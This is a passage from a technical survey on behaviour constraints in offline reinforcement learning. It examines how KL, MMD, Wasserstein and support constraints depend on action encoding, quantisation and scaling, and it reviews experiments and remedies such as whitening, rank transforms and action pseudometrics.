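Luo and colleagues credit much of the gain to exact constraints, particularly on narrow data from human operators. Their results for plain imitation point to another cause, because the codebook raised imitation scores from 12 to 21 on Adroit and from 17 to 57 on the kitchen tasks, although imitation has no constraint to compute. A policy over codes can represent several separate movements, whereas their continuous imitation policy had a single peak. On the kitchen tasks, imitation with codes also scored well above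 BRAC with codes and an exact KL.

With the codebook, BRAC scored lower on eight of the twelve locomotion datasets, including a drop from 73.7 to 0.4 on mixed data for Walker2d. Its average still rose because of large gains on the other four, such as from 50.7 to 98.8 on one Hopper dataset.

On Robomimic, a set of robot-arm tasks with 200 human demonstrations each, the codebook raised average success from 24% to 47% for IQL, from 17% to 43% for CQL and from 23% to 42% for imitation. The earlier Robomimic study had reached 64% by imitation alone, with continuous actions, a mixture of normal distributions as the policy and extensive tuning, so discrete codes are not the only way to handle varied demonstrations.

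On expert data for Hopper, BRAC scored between 105.7 and 108.3 with codebooks of 16, 32, 64 and 128 entries. KL grows with the number of codes, but this seems to do little harm here, probably because an expert β concentrates on a few codes however many are available. For IQL on mixed locomotion data, removing the state from the encoder and decoder reduced the average score from 47.1 to 6.7, so a few codes suffice only if the action each one represents can vary with the state.

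SAQ still depends on the original action coordinates. Relabelling the codes leaves the exact KL unchanged, but the training loss determines which actions share a code, and part of that loss is the error in reconstructing actions. If the decoder has a fixed spread, this error depends on the action units. Recording the shoulder angle in degrees and the elbow angle in radians would therefore produce a codebook that distinguishes shoulder positions finely but barely distinguishes elbow positions.

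### Projecting a continuous policy onto 256 codes

Khan, Nahim and colleagues (2026) report a much larger loss from quantisation in *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions*. They evaluated a continuous flow policy, QIPO, on six locomotion datasets, once with its own actions and once with each action projected onto a shared codebook of 256 entries. The last column gives the score of their own method, QDFM, which learns a policy directly over the same 256 codes.

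| Dataset | QIPO, continuous | QIPO, projected | QDFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 48.1 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 92.4 | 8.6 | 6.0 |
| Hopper, expert | 44.1 | 25.2 | 17.7 |
| Hopper, medium | 73.1 | 49.0 | 37.8 |
| Walker2d, expert | 9.9 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Walker2d, medium | 79.6 | 34.7 | 14.0 |

Projecting QIPO's actions onto the codebook reduced its return by between 33% and 92%. The projection came after training, so this drop measures how much precision the robots need, not the effect of a behaviour constraint. A single codebook for all states inevitably loses some precision. HalfCheetah has six action coordinates, so 256 codes spread evenly give about 2.5 values per coordinate. Hopper has three, which gives about 6.3 values per coordinate, and its return fell less.

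QDFM scores lower still, although under ideal conditions one training step gives the policy proportional to β exp(Q/α), the optimum under a KL penalty. In practice, each step starts from the current policy instead of β. Khan and colleagues show that k exact steps of this kind lead to β exp(kQ/α), so the effective α shrinks as training continues. On the two datasets they tried, restarting each step from an estimate of β gave similar returns with much less variation between runs.

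They also varied the number of codes. Averaged over the six datasets, QDFM's raw return was 52 with 8 codes, 140 with 16, 87 with 32, 119 with 64 and 498 with 256. Using more codes represents actions more precisely, but it can also strengthen a KL penalty on a concentrated policy. The trend is uneven and runs vary widely, so these results are not enough to separate the two effects.

Khan and colleagues adapt one of their baselines to discrete actions. The original continuous method sets a threshold using the policy's density a certain number of standard deviations from its mean. They note that this threshold "does not directly transfer" to a policy over codes. Instead, they take the smallest set of codes that contains the same share of probability, such as 68% for one standard deviation, and use the log probability of the least likely code in the set as the threshold. They also set the baseline's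 target entropy to 0.1 times the logarithm of the number of codes, so that it grows with the codebook.

### A bound on the value lost to binning

How much return can an agent lose if it may only use one representative action from each bin? Neggatu, Houssineau and Montana (2026), in *Action-Free Offline-to-Online RL via Discretised State Policies*, give a bound. Let V* be the best achievable value with all actions, V*_D the best with representatives only, and Δr the difference between the largest and smallest possible rewards. Let κ_bin be the largest KL between the distribution of next states after an action and after its bin's representative, taking the smaller of the two directions for each pair. Then, in every state,

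|V* − V*_D| ≤ Δr / (1 − γ) + γ Δr √(κ_bin / 2) / (1 − γ)².

The proof compares an optimal action with its representative. Their immediate rewards may differ, which gives the first term, and they may lead to different next states, which gives the second term through Pinsker's inequality. Relabelling the bins does not change κ_bin because it measures differences in physical outcomes.

The bound as stated is vacuous because, however narrow the bins are, its first term alone equals Δr/(1 − γ), the largest possible difference between two values. The same term undermines the paper's main theorem, which concerns bins for changes of state. The paper's algorithm predicts these changes when a dataset lacks actions. The theorem states an error of order √M/k for k equal bins in each of M state coordinates, but in the proof only the second term shrinks at this rate.

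The first term is easy to fix for binned actions. The proof replaces the difference in immediate reward between an action and its representative with Δr. Keeping the largest such difference, ρ, instead makes the first term ρ/(1 − γ), which shrinks with the bins if reward changes smoothly with the action. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the second term still falls below 1 only if κ_bin is below about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

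### Distances between tokens

Language models offer the clearest test of a Wasserstein constraint on discrete actions, because they already have a distance between tokens. The model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token. In preference fine-tuning, a separate network trained on human judgements scores each response, and reinforcement learning raises the score while a penalty keeps the model close to a reference model. Unlike in offline control, the model generates new responses throughout training, and the training program can read the reference model's probabilities directly, so it doesn't need a clone of β.

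In *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Na, Na and colleagues (2026) object that KL compares probabilities only at identical tokens. If the reference model mostly outputs "cat", f-divergences such as KL can put a policy that outputs "kitten" as far away as one that outputs "table". Their method, Wasserstein Policy Regularization, measures the distance between two tokens as the Euclidean distance between their embeddings, the vectors that represent them in the reference model. These vectors stay fixed during training.

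An exact Wasserstein distance over a large vocabulary is too slow to compute for every token of every response, so the method uses the Sinkhorn distance,

min over couplings P of [ Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ − H(P) / λ ]

where C contains the distances between tokens, H(P) is the entropy of the plan and λ is 100. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The program computes Kᵢⱼ = exp(−λ Cᵢⱼ) once. It keeps the 512 nearest neighbours of each token and treats all other tokens as infinitely far away.
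2. At each position in a response, it keeps the 128 most likely tokens of each policy and the token that the model actually chose, and pools the remaining probability.
3. It finds positive vectors u and v such that the plan uᵢ Kᵢⱼ vⱼ has π as its row sums and the reference policy as its column sums. It does so by correcting rows and columns in turn, 10 times for summaries and up to 50 times for dialogue.
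4. It subtracts α log(uᵢ)/λ from the reward for token i, and an ordinary algorithm, PPO, does the rest.

The paper's algorithm has a minus sign in front of the logarithm, but the definition of u in its proof requires a plus. Training takes 2.5% longer per step than with KL.

The embeddings now serve as the action coordinates. Doubling all of them doubles every distance, so keeping the same constraint requires halving both λ and α. If an engineer doubled the embeddings and adjusted the layers that use them to compensate, the model's output and KL would stay the same, but the Wasserstein penalty would change.

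The entropy term adds another dependence on scale. For a fixed reference policy, the π with the lowest Sinkhorn distance is a blurred copy of that policy, in which each token's probability is spread over itself and its neighbours in proportion to exp(−λC). At λ = 100, a token at distance 0.1 receives almost nothing, while one at distance 0.01 receives 37% as much as the original token keeps.

Na and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a model with two billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful conversations. They tried eight values of α for each divergence. They then had GPT-4 compare pairs of responses to 50 prompts, and repeated this five times. The table gives the share of comparisons that each method won.

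| Penalty | Summaries, against reference | Summaries, against KL | Dialogue, against reference | Dialogue, against KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π, β) | 85% | – | 83% | – |
| KL(β, π) | 32% | 4% | 81% | 56% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 54% | 20% | 74% | 42% |
| α-divergence | 72% | 30% | 79% | 52% |
| Total variation | 36% | 5% | 75% | 38% |
| χ² | 90% | 54% | 80% | 34% |
| Wasserstein | 92% | 61% | 85% | 62% |

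The advantage over KL is clear for this model but smaller elsewhere. With Gemma-7B, the Wasserstein version won 53% of 250 comparisons with KL on summaries, which is not statistically distinguishable from a tie. With a Qwen model of 1.8 billion parameters, it won 56% of comparisons on dialogue. On programming problems, the Wasserstein version solved 8.8% at the first attempt, compared with 8.3% for KL.

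Total variation is the most informative baseline, since W1 reduces to it when all tokens are equally far apart. But Na and colleagues computed the two penalties differently, so total variation's poor results do not prove that the distances between tokens matter. Their total variation penalty for a chosen token is ½|1 − β/π|, which becomes very large when π gives the token much less probability than the reference model does. They attribute the weak results on summaries to instability from such ratios. They did not report a fairer control, which would run the Sinkhorn calculation with equal or shuffled distances.

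Other evidence only weakly supports the role of meaning. Replacing Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which compares the directions of embeddings and ignores their lengths, raised the win rate against KL from 61% to 64%, a difference within the variation between repetitions. Both distances use the same embeddings, so this comparison tests the distance formula more than the information in the embeddings. The Wasserstein penalty correlates better than KL with a separate measure of similarity in meaning, but the correlations are low (0.22 against 0.17 on summaries, and 0.17 against 0.02 on dialogue).

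The penalty strength α has to be tuned for each task. The best α for the Wasserstein penalty was ten times that for KL on summaries (0.05 against 0.005) but half that for KL on dialogue (0.0005 against 0.001). Na and colleagues report that a wider range of α works for the Wasserstein penalty than for f-divergences, though they still had to search for a value.

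## What the head-to-head experiments found

Two papers from 2019 compared behaviour constraints on the same simulated robots and reached different conclusions. Kumar and colleagues found that MMD worked better than KL. Wu and colleagues tuned each penalty separately and found no consistent difference between MMD, KL and Wasserstein.

### BEAR with MMD and with KL

Kumar and colleagues replaced BEAR's limit on MMD with a limit on KL. They trained both versions on "medium-quality" data, a million transitions from a partially trained policy, and measured both divergences against a fitted model of β.

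Training with the KL constraint failed badly on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and Walker2d, a two-legged one, and the Q-values tended to diverge. But KL worked well on HalfCheetah, where the agent learned faster than with MMD. It also did well on data from fully trained policies.

BEAR's automatic adjustment of α was always unstable with KL, so Kumar and colleagues also searched extensively for a good α by hand. That stopped the instability, but on Hopper and Walker2d the KL version still got a lower return than an MMD version they had not tuned well. They took this, along with the slightly better results from four samples than from ten, as evidence for constraining a policy's support rather than its density.

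MMD had a small advantage in this comparison because BEAR computes it on latent actions, before tanh is applied, which worked better than computing it on the actions after tanh. Exact KL is the same before and after tanh, so computing it on latent actions could not improve it.

### Four penalties, each with its own search

Wu and colleagues added Ant, a four-legged robot, to the other three. For each robot they trained a policy online until it reached a set return, then collected five datasets of one million transitions. One dataset came from this policy alone. The other four each took 40% of their transitions from the policy, 40% from a noisy version of it and 20% from purely random actions. The noisy versions either replaced 10% or 30% of actions with random ones, or added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.3.

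"Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning" compared four penalties: MMD, KL estimated with a cloned policy, KL estimated with a discriminator, and Wasserstein-1 distance estimated with a discriminator. For every combination of penalty and robot, it tested six policy learning rates, from 0.000003 to 0.001, and five penalty strengths, then kept the setting with the best average return over the five datasets.

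The table averages their published scores over those datasets. In these runs the algorithm also subtracted the penalty inside the bootstrapped target. This usually worked slightly better than penalising the policy alone.

| Penalty | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 2,684 | 6,300 | 2,036 | 3,090 |
| KL, cloned policy | 2,561 | 6,169 | 2,389 | 3,096 |
| KL, discriminator | 2,411 | 6,193 | 1,908 | 3,147 |
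| W1, discriminator | 2,487 | 5,987 | 1,957 | 2,795 |
| Partially trained policy | 1,241 | 4,206 | 1,202 | 1,439 |

All four penalties far outperform the partially trained policy, and no penalty leads on every robot. W1 never comes first, but it usually trails by a small margin. The largest relative gap is on Hopper, where cloned KL leads MMD by about 350. That lead isn't decisive, because cloned KL's own scores there range from 1,851 to 2,892 across the five datasets.

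Where the algorithm applies the penalty matters about as much as which divergence it uses. On the Ant robot, removing the MMD penalty from the target and keeping it only in the policy update lowers the average return from 2,684 to 2,412, a drop as large as the gap between the best and worst divergences.

Wu and colleagues also briefly tried relaxed versions of KL and Wasserstein that compare supports instead of full distributions, and saw no clear benefit. They suspect that even noisy data contain little variety of actions in any one state, because the noise mostly takes the robot to different states. Matching β's support would then be nearly the same as matching its density. They expect the distinction to matter more in problems with few states or a single decision.

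The way they ran the trained policies may also have hidden some differences. At each step, their program drew ten actions from π and executed the one with the highest Q. If Q has no ties, the resulting policy has a KL divergence of log 10 − 0.9, or about 1.4, from π. This is nearly three times the KL between π and β in the running example, and it is the same for every penalty and every one-to-one encoding.

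### Why the two papers disagree

The extra noise in Wu and colleagues' data does not explain the disagreement. On their noise-free datasets, which are the closest match to Kumar and colleagues' medium-quality data, KL outscored MMD by 2,574 to 2,334 on Hopper and 2,744 to 2,670 on Walker2d when the penalty was applied only to the policy, as in BEAR.

Tuning is a more likely explanation for the gap between KL and MMD. Wu and colleagues report that KL looked worse when they reused the settings they had tuned for MMD, and that those settings alone caused the difference. This is easy to believe given their search ranges for the weight α, which ran from 3 to 300 for MMD, from 0.1 to 10 for KL and from 0.3 to 30 for Wasserstein. Three of the five MMD weights they tried were larger than any KL weight.

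In the running example, moving the hand forward by 1 cm gives a squared MMD of about 0.025, using a Laplacian kernel of width 20 cm, and a KL of 0.5. At α = 100, the penalty for that move is therefore about 2.5 under MMD and 50 under KL. If Q rises by 2 per centimetre, the best policy under that KL penalty moves the hand by only 0.02 cm.

But a reused α cannot fully explain the difference, because Kumar and colleagues tuned α for KL by hand. An excessive KL penalty should also make the policy imitate the data rather than make the Q-values diverge. The policy learning rate may account for some of the remaining difference. Wu and colleagues found early on that it had a significant effect and searched over it for every penalty, whereas Kumar and colleagues describe a search over α. Neither paper isolates the learning rate's effect on the comparison.

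The MMD results in Kumar and colleagues' comparison are also hard to interpret as a test of a limit. When Wu and colleagues reran BEAR, the penalty weight α kept rising, so the original ablation may have compared a heavy MMD penalty with a KL limit that the algorithm could not enforce stably. When Wu and colleagues tuned both α and the threshold ε, a fixed α did modestly but consistently better than one adjusted to meet a limit.

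In these experiments, MMD and KL measured against a cloned behavior policy were about equally sensitive to tuning. The two penalties estimated with a discriminator, one of which is W1 (the Wasserstein distance), were more sensitive. With only five strengths to choose from, a sensitive penalty is more likely to miss its best setting. W1's lower scores could therefore come from how the program estimates it.

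Wu and colleagues' comparison deserves more weight because they ran the same hyperparameter search for every penalty, on more robots and datasets. But they tuned using returns from the real environment, so their results show what each penalty can achieve when tuned well. They found that the average learned Q-value could not replace those returns as a guide to good settings, so someone with only a dataset may get much worse results from any of the four penalties.

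Later surveys interpret this evidence differently. Levine and colleagues write that integral probability metrics, the family that includes MMD and W1, have more favourable theoretical and empirical properties for offline learning, but Wu and colleagues' scores do not support the empirical part of that claim. Zhu and colleagues conclude from the same experiments that simple behaviour regularisation is the essential ingredient. They also caution that performance comparisons often depend heavily on the tasks and experimental settings.

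### A later test on mixed data

BRAC+ (Zhang et al.) compared its upper bound on KL with MMD on six D4RL datasets, using three random seeds. The two performed about equally on both Hopper datasets, and KL was slightly better on medium-quality data for HalfCheetah and Walker2d. For the same two robots, KL was far better on datasets that combine data from a medium and an expert policy, where MMD did no better than imitation.

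Zhang and colleagues attribute MMD's failure to the several peaks in these data, but their own results suggest that the peaks are only part of the cause. Their main table lists BEAR, which also uses MMD, at 53.4 on the combined HalfCheetah data and 40.1 on the combined Walker2d data, compared with 35.8 and 6.4 for imitation. MMD can therefore beat imitation on both datasets, so some of the failure must come from the implementation or its settings.

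The KL constraint also needed substantial tuning in this comparison, even though the actions were not re-encoded. Zhang and colleagues set its threshold by finding the lowest KL value their policy could reach and adding an allowance, which was 0.2 for the combined datasets and 7.0 for medium-quality HalfCheetah data.

### What a fixed encoding leaves untested

All of these comparisons used a single encoding for each robot's logged actions. Every coordinate was a motor command between −1 and 1, so a full-range change counted equally at every joint, and nearby commands usually had similar effects. Euclidean distance was therefore a reasonable ground metric, and the scores could not reflect KL's main advantage, which is that nobody has to choose such a metric.

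Retuning α would also have kept most changes of unit from affecting the scores. Suppose the best weight for a W1 penalty is 3, the middle of Wu and colleagues' range. If every action code becomes ten times as large, the best weight falls to 0.3, which is still in the range, so the search can recover the original policy. Unequal rescaling, which no choice of α can correct, did not occur in these datasets. The comparisons of Q-DOT with other methods have the same limitation.

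*User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explicitly follows the usual convention, assuming that actions lie between −1 and 1 and scaling the rewards to about the size of the resulting squared penalty.

An experiment in *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* gives some idea of how much a badly scaled objective lowers scores. It trains three policies with the same learned Q-values, changing only how the policy's objective normalises Q. With one α for all ten environments, the best average score was 49.3 with Q divided by the average size of the advantage, 29.5 with Q divided by its own average size, as in TD3+BC, and 24.5 with no normalisation.

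Dividing by the size of Q works poorly here because most of Q is a baseline that doesn't depend on the action. After the division, the scale of the differences between actions still varies 15-fold across environments. Multiplying the action codes by 3.9 would also shift the balance between Q and a squared-distance penalty 15-fold, and switching from radians to degrees multiplies the codes by 57. The experiment did not change action units, but a careless unit conversion could cause larger errors of scale than the ones it studied.

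### Experiments that change the encoding

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 vary the action encoding, mostly in robot imitation or online reinforcement learning. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) studies vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *E0* (2025) studies one that predicts discrete action codes. The table gives average success rates for different encodings.

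| Study | Encodings compared | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| *From Foundation to Application* | Scaled by mean and standard deviation / by minimum and maximum / by 1st and 99th percentiles | 55.0% / 47.5% / 47.4% |
| *From Foundation to Application* | Relative / absolute joint actions | 55.0% / 33.7% |
| *From Foundation to Application* | Hand coordinates / joint coordinates | 56.0% / 55.0% |
| *E0* | Scaled by mean and standard deviation / by quantiles | 7.6% / 84.3% |

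The two studies rank the scaling methods in opposite orders. *From Foundation to Application* argues that scaling by the minimum and maximum compresses the action targets too much, while scaling by the mean and standard deviation preserves large corrective movements. In *E0*, scaling by the mean and standard deviation almost destroyed performance on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, with no successes in one of its four groups. A likely reason is that values scaled this way have no fixed bounds, so they fit poorly into a fixed set of discrete codes. The best scaling seems to depend on the model that predicts the actions.

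Comparing relative and absolute actions is useful because, in theory, the choice between them does not affect the constraints. An absolute action gives a target position for each joint, and a relative action subtracts the joint's current position. Within one state, this shifts every action that π or β might take by the same amount, which does not change KL, a Euclidean Wasserstein distance, MMD with a Gaussian or Laplacian kernel, or support membership. Success nevertheless rose from 33.7% to 55.0%. (The normalisation that usually follows does change distances, because relative actions have a different spread.) An encoding can therefore make a large difference simply by giving the network an easier target to learn.

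*Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (2026) reports a large comparison on three hardware platforms. Delta actions, which specify changes, worked better than absolute targets, though the gain was small in some settings. Joint coordinates were more reliable than hand coordinates in most cases, and their advantage grew with more data and training.

*EigenDEXplore* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to control robot hands and compares absolute joint targets with delta actions, which are increments to the previous joint target. Delta actions matched absolute targets under one training protocol and performed much worse under another. They also affect exploration, because random changes accumulate from step to step, so these results don't isolate the effect of the encoding.

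*A Primer on SO(3) Action Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rescales actions in three online algorithms. It encodes a rotation as a vector whose direction gives the axis and whose length gives the angle. The environment limits the angle of each step, so without rescaling, much of the vector space lies beyond the limit and many vectors produce the same rotation. Restricting the vectors to the allowed angles raised the final average reward by 1.5 to 2.

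None of these runs had a behaviour policy, but they show that the same change of scale can severely harm one algorithm and leave another unharmed. With soft actor-critic, a small number of the 50 runs without rescaling made no significant progress. The paper attributes this to the entropy bonus, which pushed actions towards large codes before the policy had learned anything useful. PPO changed least because its initial actions are close to zero.

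In offline learning, an ablation in *Reinforcement Learning via Fixed-point Flow Matching* (2026) comes closest to a test of scale. It varies a strength parameter, 1/λ, from 1 to 30 and compares a fixed normaliser with one that adapts during training. The best value of 1/λ depended on the normaliser. It was 30 with the fixed one and 1 with the adaptive one.

A third version of the normaliser adapts to each action coordinate separately but keeps its average at 1, which corrects for differences of scale between coordinates without changing the overall strength. On manipulation tasks, all three versions performed alike. On locomotion, the third version improved from 0.82 to 0.93 as 1/λ increased, much as the fixed version did. The overall strength therefore mattered more than the correction for each coordinate, as expected if the coordinates already had similar scales. Testing the invariance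 would require deliberately rescaling some coordinates.

*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) deliberately rescales actions in a simulated maze with two rooms. In one room, the environment doubles every action and halves the permitted range, so the agent can make the same movements in both rooms but needs different action values to do so. The network learned similar internal representations for matching positions in the two rooms, as the paper's theory predicts. The experiment does not include a behaviour constraint, but its design would be well suited to testing one.

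None of these studies separates the effect of re-encoding on the behaviour constraint from its other effects. Rescaling the actions in a dataset changes the penalty, but it also changes the inputs to the Q-network, the outputs of the policy and the fit of any model of β. A cleaner experiment would leave all the networks in one encoding, convert the actions only when computing D, and keep α fixed. Repeating the run with α retuned could then separate a change in the strength of the constraint from a change in which policies count as close to β.

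The well-known comparisons of KL, Wasserstein, MMD and support constraints do not isolate the choice of action coordinates, though an experiment that does may exist. Kumar and colleagues came close by comparing MMD before and after tanh, but they reported no numbers. Work by He and colleagues isolated the choice of coordinates, but for an entropy bonus in online training.

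## Ways to make a distance-based constraint less dependent on the encoding

A constraint that is invariant under every relabelling cannot reflect distance, as swapping the codes for 1 mm and 80 mm showed. Even if it is invariant only under changes of unit and origin, a constraint computed from the two policies alone cannot treat two nearly identical deterministic policies as nearly the same. Remedies therefore need more information, such as the spread of the logged actions or the rewards that followed them.

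### Why the two policies are not enough

The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose D depends only on the two action distributions, π and β.
2. Suppose D keeps its value under every invertible linear map with a shift, F(a) = Ma + v.
3. Let π always choose x and β always choose a different action y. For any other two distinct actions x′ and y′, some F sends x to x′ and y to y′. With one coordinate, it is F(a) = x′ + (a − x)(y′ − x′)/(y − x). With several, some invertible matrix M turns y − x into y′ − x′, because neither vector is zero.
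4. D therefore has the same value for every pair of different deterministic policies. If D has to fall to zero as x approaches y, that value must be zero, and D cannot tell any two deterministic policies apart.

For two different deterministic policies, the constant is infinity for KL and 1 for total variation. The argument doesn't apply to policies with some spread, because the spread provides a unit of length that a deterministic policy lacks. For example, KL between normal policies scales the distance between their means by β's standard deviation.

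A related theorem suggests the same conclusion, though it concerns formulas rather than invariance. An integral probability metric is the largest difference between the expected values of f under π and under β, where f ranges over a chosen class of test functions. W1 and MMD are integral probability metrics in their dual forms, and so is total variation, whose test functions have bounded absolute value. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) proves that total variation, up to a constant factor, is the only f-divergence that is also an integral probability metric, except for trivial measures that give every pair of different policies the same value, zero or infinity.

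The proof uses the fact that every integral probability metric is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. An f-divergence has both properties only if the graph of f is two straight lines that meet at 1, and every such f gives a multiple of ∫ |π(a) − β(a)| da.

An integral probability metric can be invariant under changes of unit without being an f-divergence, so the theorem alone does not explain the trade-off. One example is the Kolmogorov distance, the largest gap between two policies' cumulative probabilities. For a single action coordinate, it stays the same under any increasing re-encoding. In the running example it is 0.38 in centimetres, millimetres and the tanh code. But it equals 1 for any two different deterministic policies, as the argument implies.

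Ignoring distance also makes estimation harder. Two samples of continuous actions almost never share a value, so the total variation between them is 1 even if both came from the same policy. Sriperumbudur and colleagues' sample estimates of W1 and MMD converge to the true values. These estimates depend on the actions only through a table of pairwise distances or similarities, so replacing that table is enough to change the metric.

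### What each remedy adds

| Remedy | Added information | Re-encodings that leave the result unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying the metric along | The map from old codes to new ones | Any one-to-one map |
| Scaling to a fixed range | The limits of each coordinate | Shifting and rescaling each coordinate |
| Standardising each coordinate | Its mean and standard deviation in the dataset | Shifting and rescaling each coordinate |
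| Whitening | The full covariance of the logged actions | Any invertible linear map with a shift |
| Rank transform | The order of the logged values in each coordinate | Any strictly increasing map of each coordinate |
| Median rule for σ | The median distance between logged actions | Shifts, rotations and uniform rescaling |

All six assume that whoever re-encodes the actions also converts or recomputes the added information. For example, if the logged actions are converted from degrees to radians but the action limits are left in degrees, the limits will not correct for the change of units.

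Carrying the metric along means decoding two actions before measuring the distance between them. If b = Ma, the old squared distance is

‖a − a′‖² = (b − b′)ᵀ (M Mᵀ)⁻¹ (b − b′)

and the same expression can go inside a kernel. This needs a record of the conversion, which an old log may lack. It also needs a sensible distance to begin with. For robotic manipulation, Zhu and colleagues suggest kinematic distance, which comes from the geometry of the arm. Suppose a straight arm measures 60 cm from shoulder to hand and 30 cm from elbow to hand. One degree of rotation then moves the hand about 1.05 cm if it happens at the shoulder and 0.52 cm at the elbow.

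Scaling to a fixed range weights the joints very differently. In the earlier example, it made a degree at the elbow count nine times as much as a degree at the shoulder, but here a degree at the elbow moves the hand half as far. Relative to hand movement, scaling therefore overweights the elbow by a factor of 18. The constraint no longer depends on the choice of units, but its distances may still not reflect which movements are small.

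The limits can come from the robot's mechanics or from the smallest and largest logged values, but faulty readings distort logged limits more easily. If the elbow data run from −10° to 10°, adding one faulty reading of 100° widens the range from 20° to 110° and shrinks the scaled distances between the other elbow readings by a factor of 5.5. Standardising is less sensitive to the same fault, which would raise the standard deviation of 10,000 readings from 2° to about 2.24°.

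### Whitening a two-joint action

Per-coordinate methods fail when a re-encoding mixes coordinates. For example, a log of the same arm movements could store either the angle of the elbow relative to the upper arm or the direction of the forearm, which is the shoulder angle plus the elbow angle.

Whitening handles this by using the covariance matrix Σ of all logged actions. The squared distance becomes

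d(a, a′)² = (a − a′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − a′).

Under b = Ma + v, the covariance becomes MΣMᵀ, so the new squared distance is

(a − a′)ᵀ Mᵀ (MΣMᵀ)⁻¹ M (a − a′) = (a − a′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − a′).

Suppose the shoulder has a standard deviation of 10° in the data, the elbow has 2°, and their correlation is 0.8, so the joints usually turn together. In degrees, the variances are 100 and 4 and the covariance is 16. Policy A shifts every logged action by +10° at the shoulder and +2° at the elbow, and policy B shifts them by +10° and −3°. Each table cell gives the length of A's shift, followed by B's.

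| Encoding | Euclidean | Standardised | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoulder and elbow, both in degrees | 10.2, 10.4 | 1.41, 1.80 | 1.05, 3.96 |
| Shoulder in radians, elbow in degrees | 2.0, 3.0 | 1.41, 1.80 | 1.05, 3.96 |
| Shoulder and forearm, both in degrees | 15.6, 12.2 | 1.43, 1.17 | 1.05, 3.96 |

Standardising corrects for the use of radians but not for the forearm code, where it makes B the closer policy. Whitening gives the same distances in all of these encodings. It puts B much farther away because B turns the joints in opposite directions, which rarely happens in the data. This is reasonable when the aim is to avoid out-of-distribution actions.

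Whitened distances become very large in directions where the data barely vary. With a correlation of 0.99 instead of 0.8, shifting only the elbow by 2° gives a whitened distance of 7.1 instead of 1.7. Sensor noise could then determine most of the constraint. If one coordinate never varies, Σ has no inverse. Programmers usually add a small constant to its diagonal, but that constant is in squared action units, so the dependence on units returns. Whitening also makes the effect of α depend on the dataset, since adding data that doubles every standard deviation halves every distance.

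The impossibility argument does not apply here because the covariance is computed from the actions in all states together. Two deterministic policies can therefore be close relative to how much actions vary in other states.

A similar idea appears in work on sampling, where an algorithm moves a set of points until they follow a target distribution. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Flows for Sampling*, note that only the Fisher–Rao metric, up to scaling, is invariant under every smooth invertible change of variables. They settle for invariance under linear maps with a shift, and modify the Wasserstein metric to achieve it. In their experiments, the resulting methods converged well on targets that were much more spread out in some directions than in others. These results support correcting for scale and correlation in general, but the experiments did not test behaviour constraints.

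### Ranks and nonlinear codes

Replacing each coordinate with its percentile in the data corrects for an increasing nonlinear code, such as the tanh of a displacement, because an increasing map preserves the order of the values. Whitening does not correct for such a code. If the percentiles come from β in the running example, the W1 distance between π and β is 0.26 whether the displacement is encoded in centimetres, in millimetres or as its tanh.

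The drawback is that percentiles measure how much data lies between two actions rather than how far apart they are. Suppose a dataset consists of displacements of 0 mm (98%), 1 mm (1%) and 80 mm (1%). If ties share their average rank, these become 0.49, 0.985 and 0.995. The distance between 0 and 1 mm is then about fifty times the distance between 1 and 80 mm.

Ranks also don't measure how far an action lies beyond the edge of the data. Displacements of 81 mm and 800 mm both have a percentile of 1, so the constraint treats a slight extrapolation the same as an extreme one, which is a serious defect for offline learning. Ranks don't help with the forearm code either, because adding two angles can change the order of the values.

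### The median rule for bandwidth

The median rule sets an MMD kernel's bandwidth σ to the median distance between pairs of actions. For a normal β with a standard deviation of 1 cm, σ is 0.95 when actions are in centimetres and 9.5 when they are in millimetres. Squared MMD in the running example is then 0.177 in every unit, whereas with a fixed σ it peaks in centimetres and is lower in larger or smaller units.

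The choice of actions used to compute the median matters. Suppose a program recomputes σ from four samples of π and four of β pooled together, and both policies are deterministic, a distance d apart. Of the 28 pairs, 16 are at distance d and 12 are at distance zero, so σ always equals d. With a Gaussian kernel, squared MMD is then 0.79 however small d is. The impossibility argument applies here because the program uses only the two policies.

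Computing σ once from the whole dataset avoids that problem but may make the kernel too wide for any single state. If displacements across the dataset have a standard deviation of 20 cm, the rule gives σ ≈ 19 cm. A Gaussian kernel that wide makes the constraint favour hitting the glass in the state where the logged movements pass 2 cm to either side of it.

### Distances based on what actions do

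Another approach is to call two actions close if they lead to similar rewards and similar next states. Dadashi, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pseudometric Learning*, build such a distance for environments in which each action has one definite outcome. For two state–action pairs with rewards r₁ and r₂ and next states s₁′ and s₂′, it satisfies

d(s₁, a₁; s₂, a₂) = |r₁ − r₂| + γ E over u of d(s₁′, u; s₂′, u)

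where u is an action drawn uniformly at random and taken in both next states. Starting from d = 0 everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly converges to a single solution. It is a pseudometric, which means that two different pairs may be at distance zero.

If the distance between two commands is based on their rewards and effects, commands that differ by a millimetre are at least 10 apart when one leaves a glass standing (reward 0) and the other knocks it over (reward −10). The wrist commands −10° and 350° are at distance zero because they do the same thing.

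Relabelling discrete actions does not change d. After one round, d is the difference in rewards, which does not involve the action codes. Each later round adds only rewards, next states and a uniform draw over the actions, which stays uniform when the actions are relabelled. For the same reason, a linear change of unit does not change d either, provided the limits of the action range change with it.

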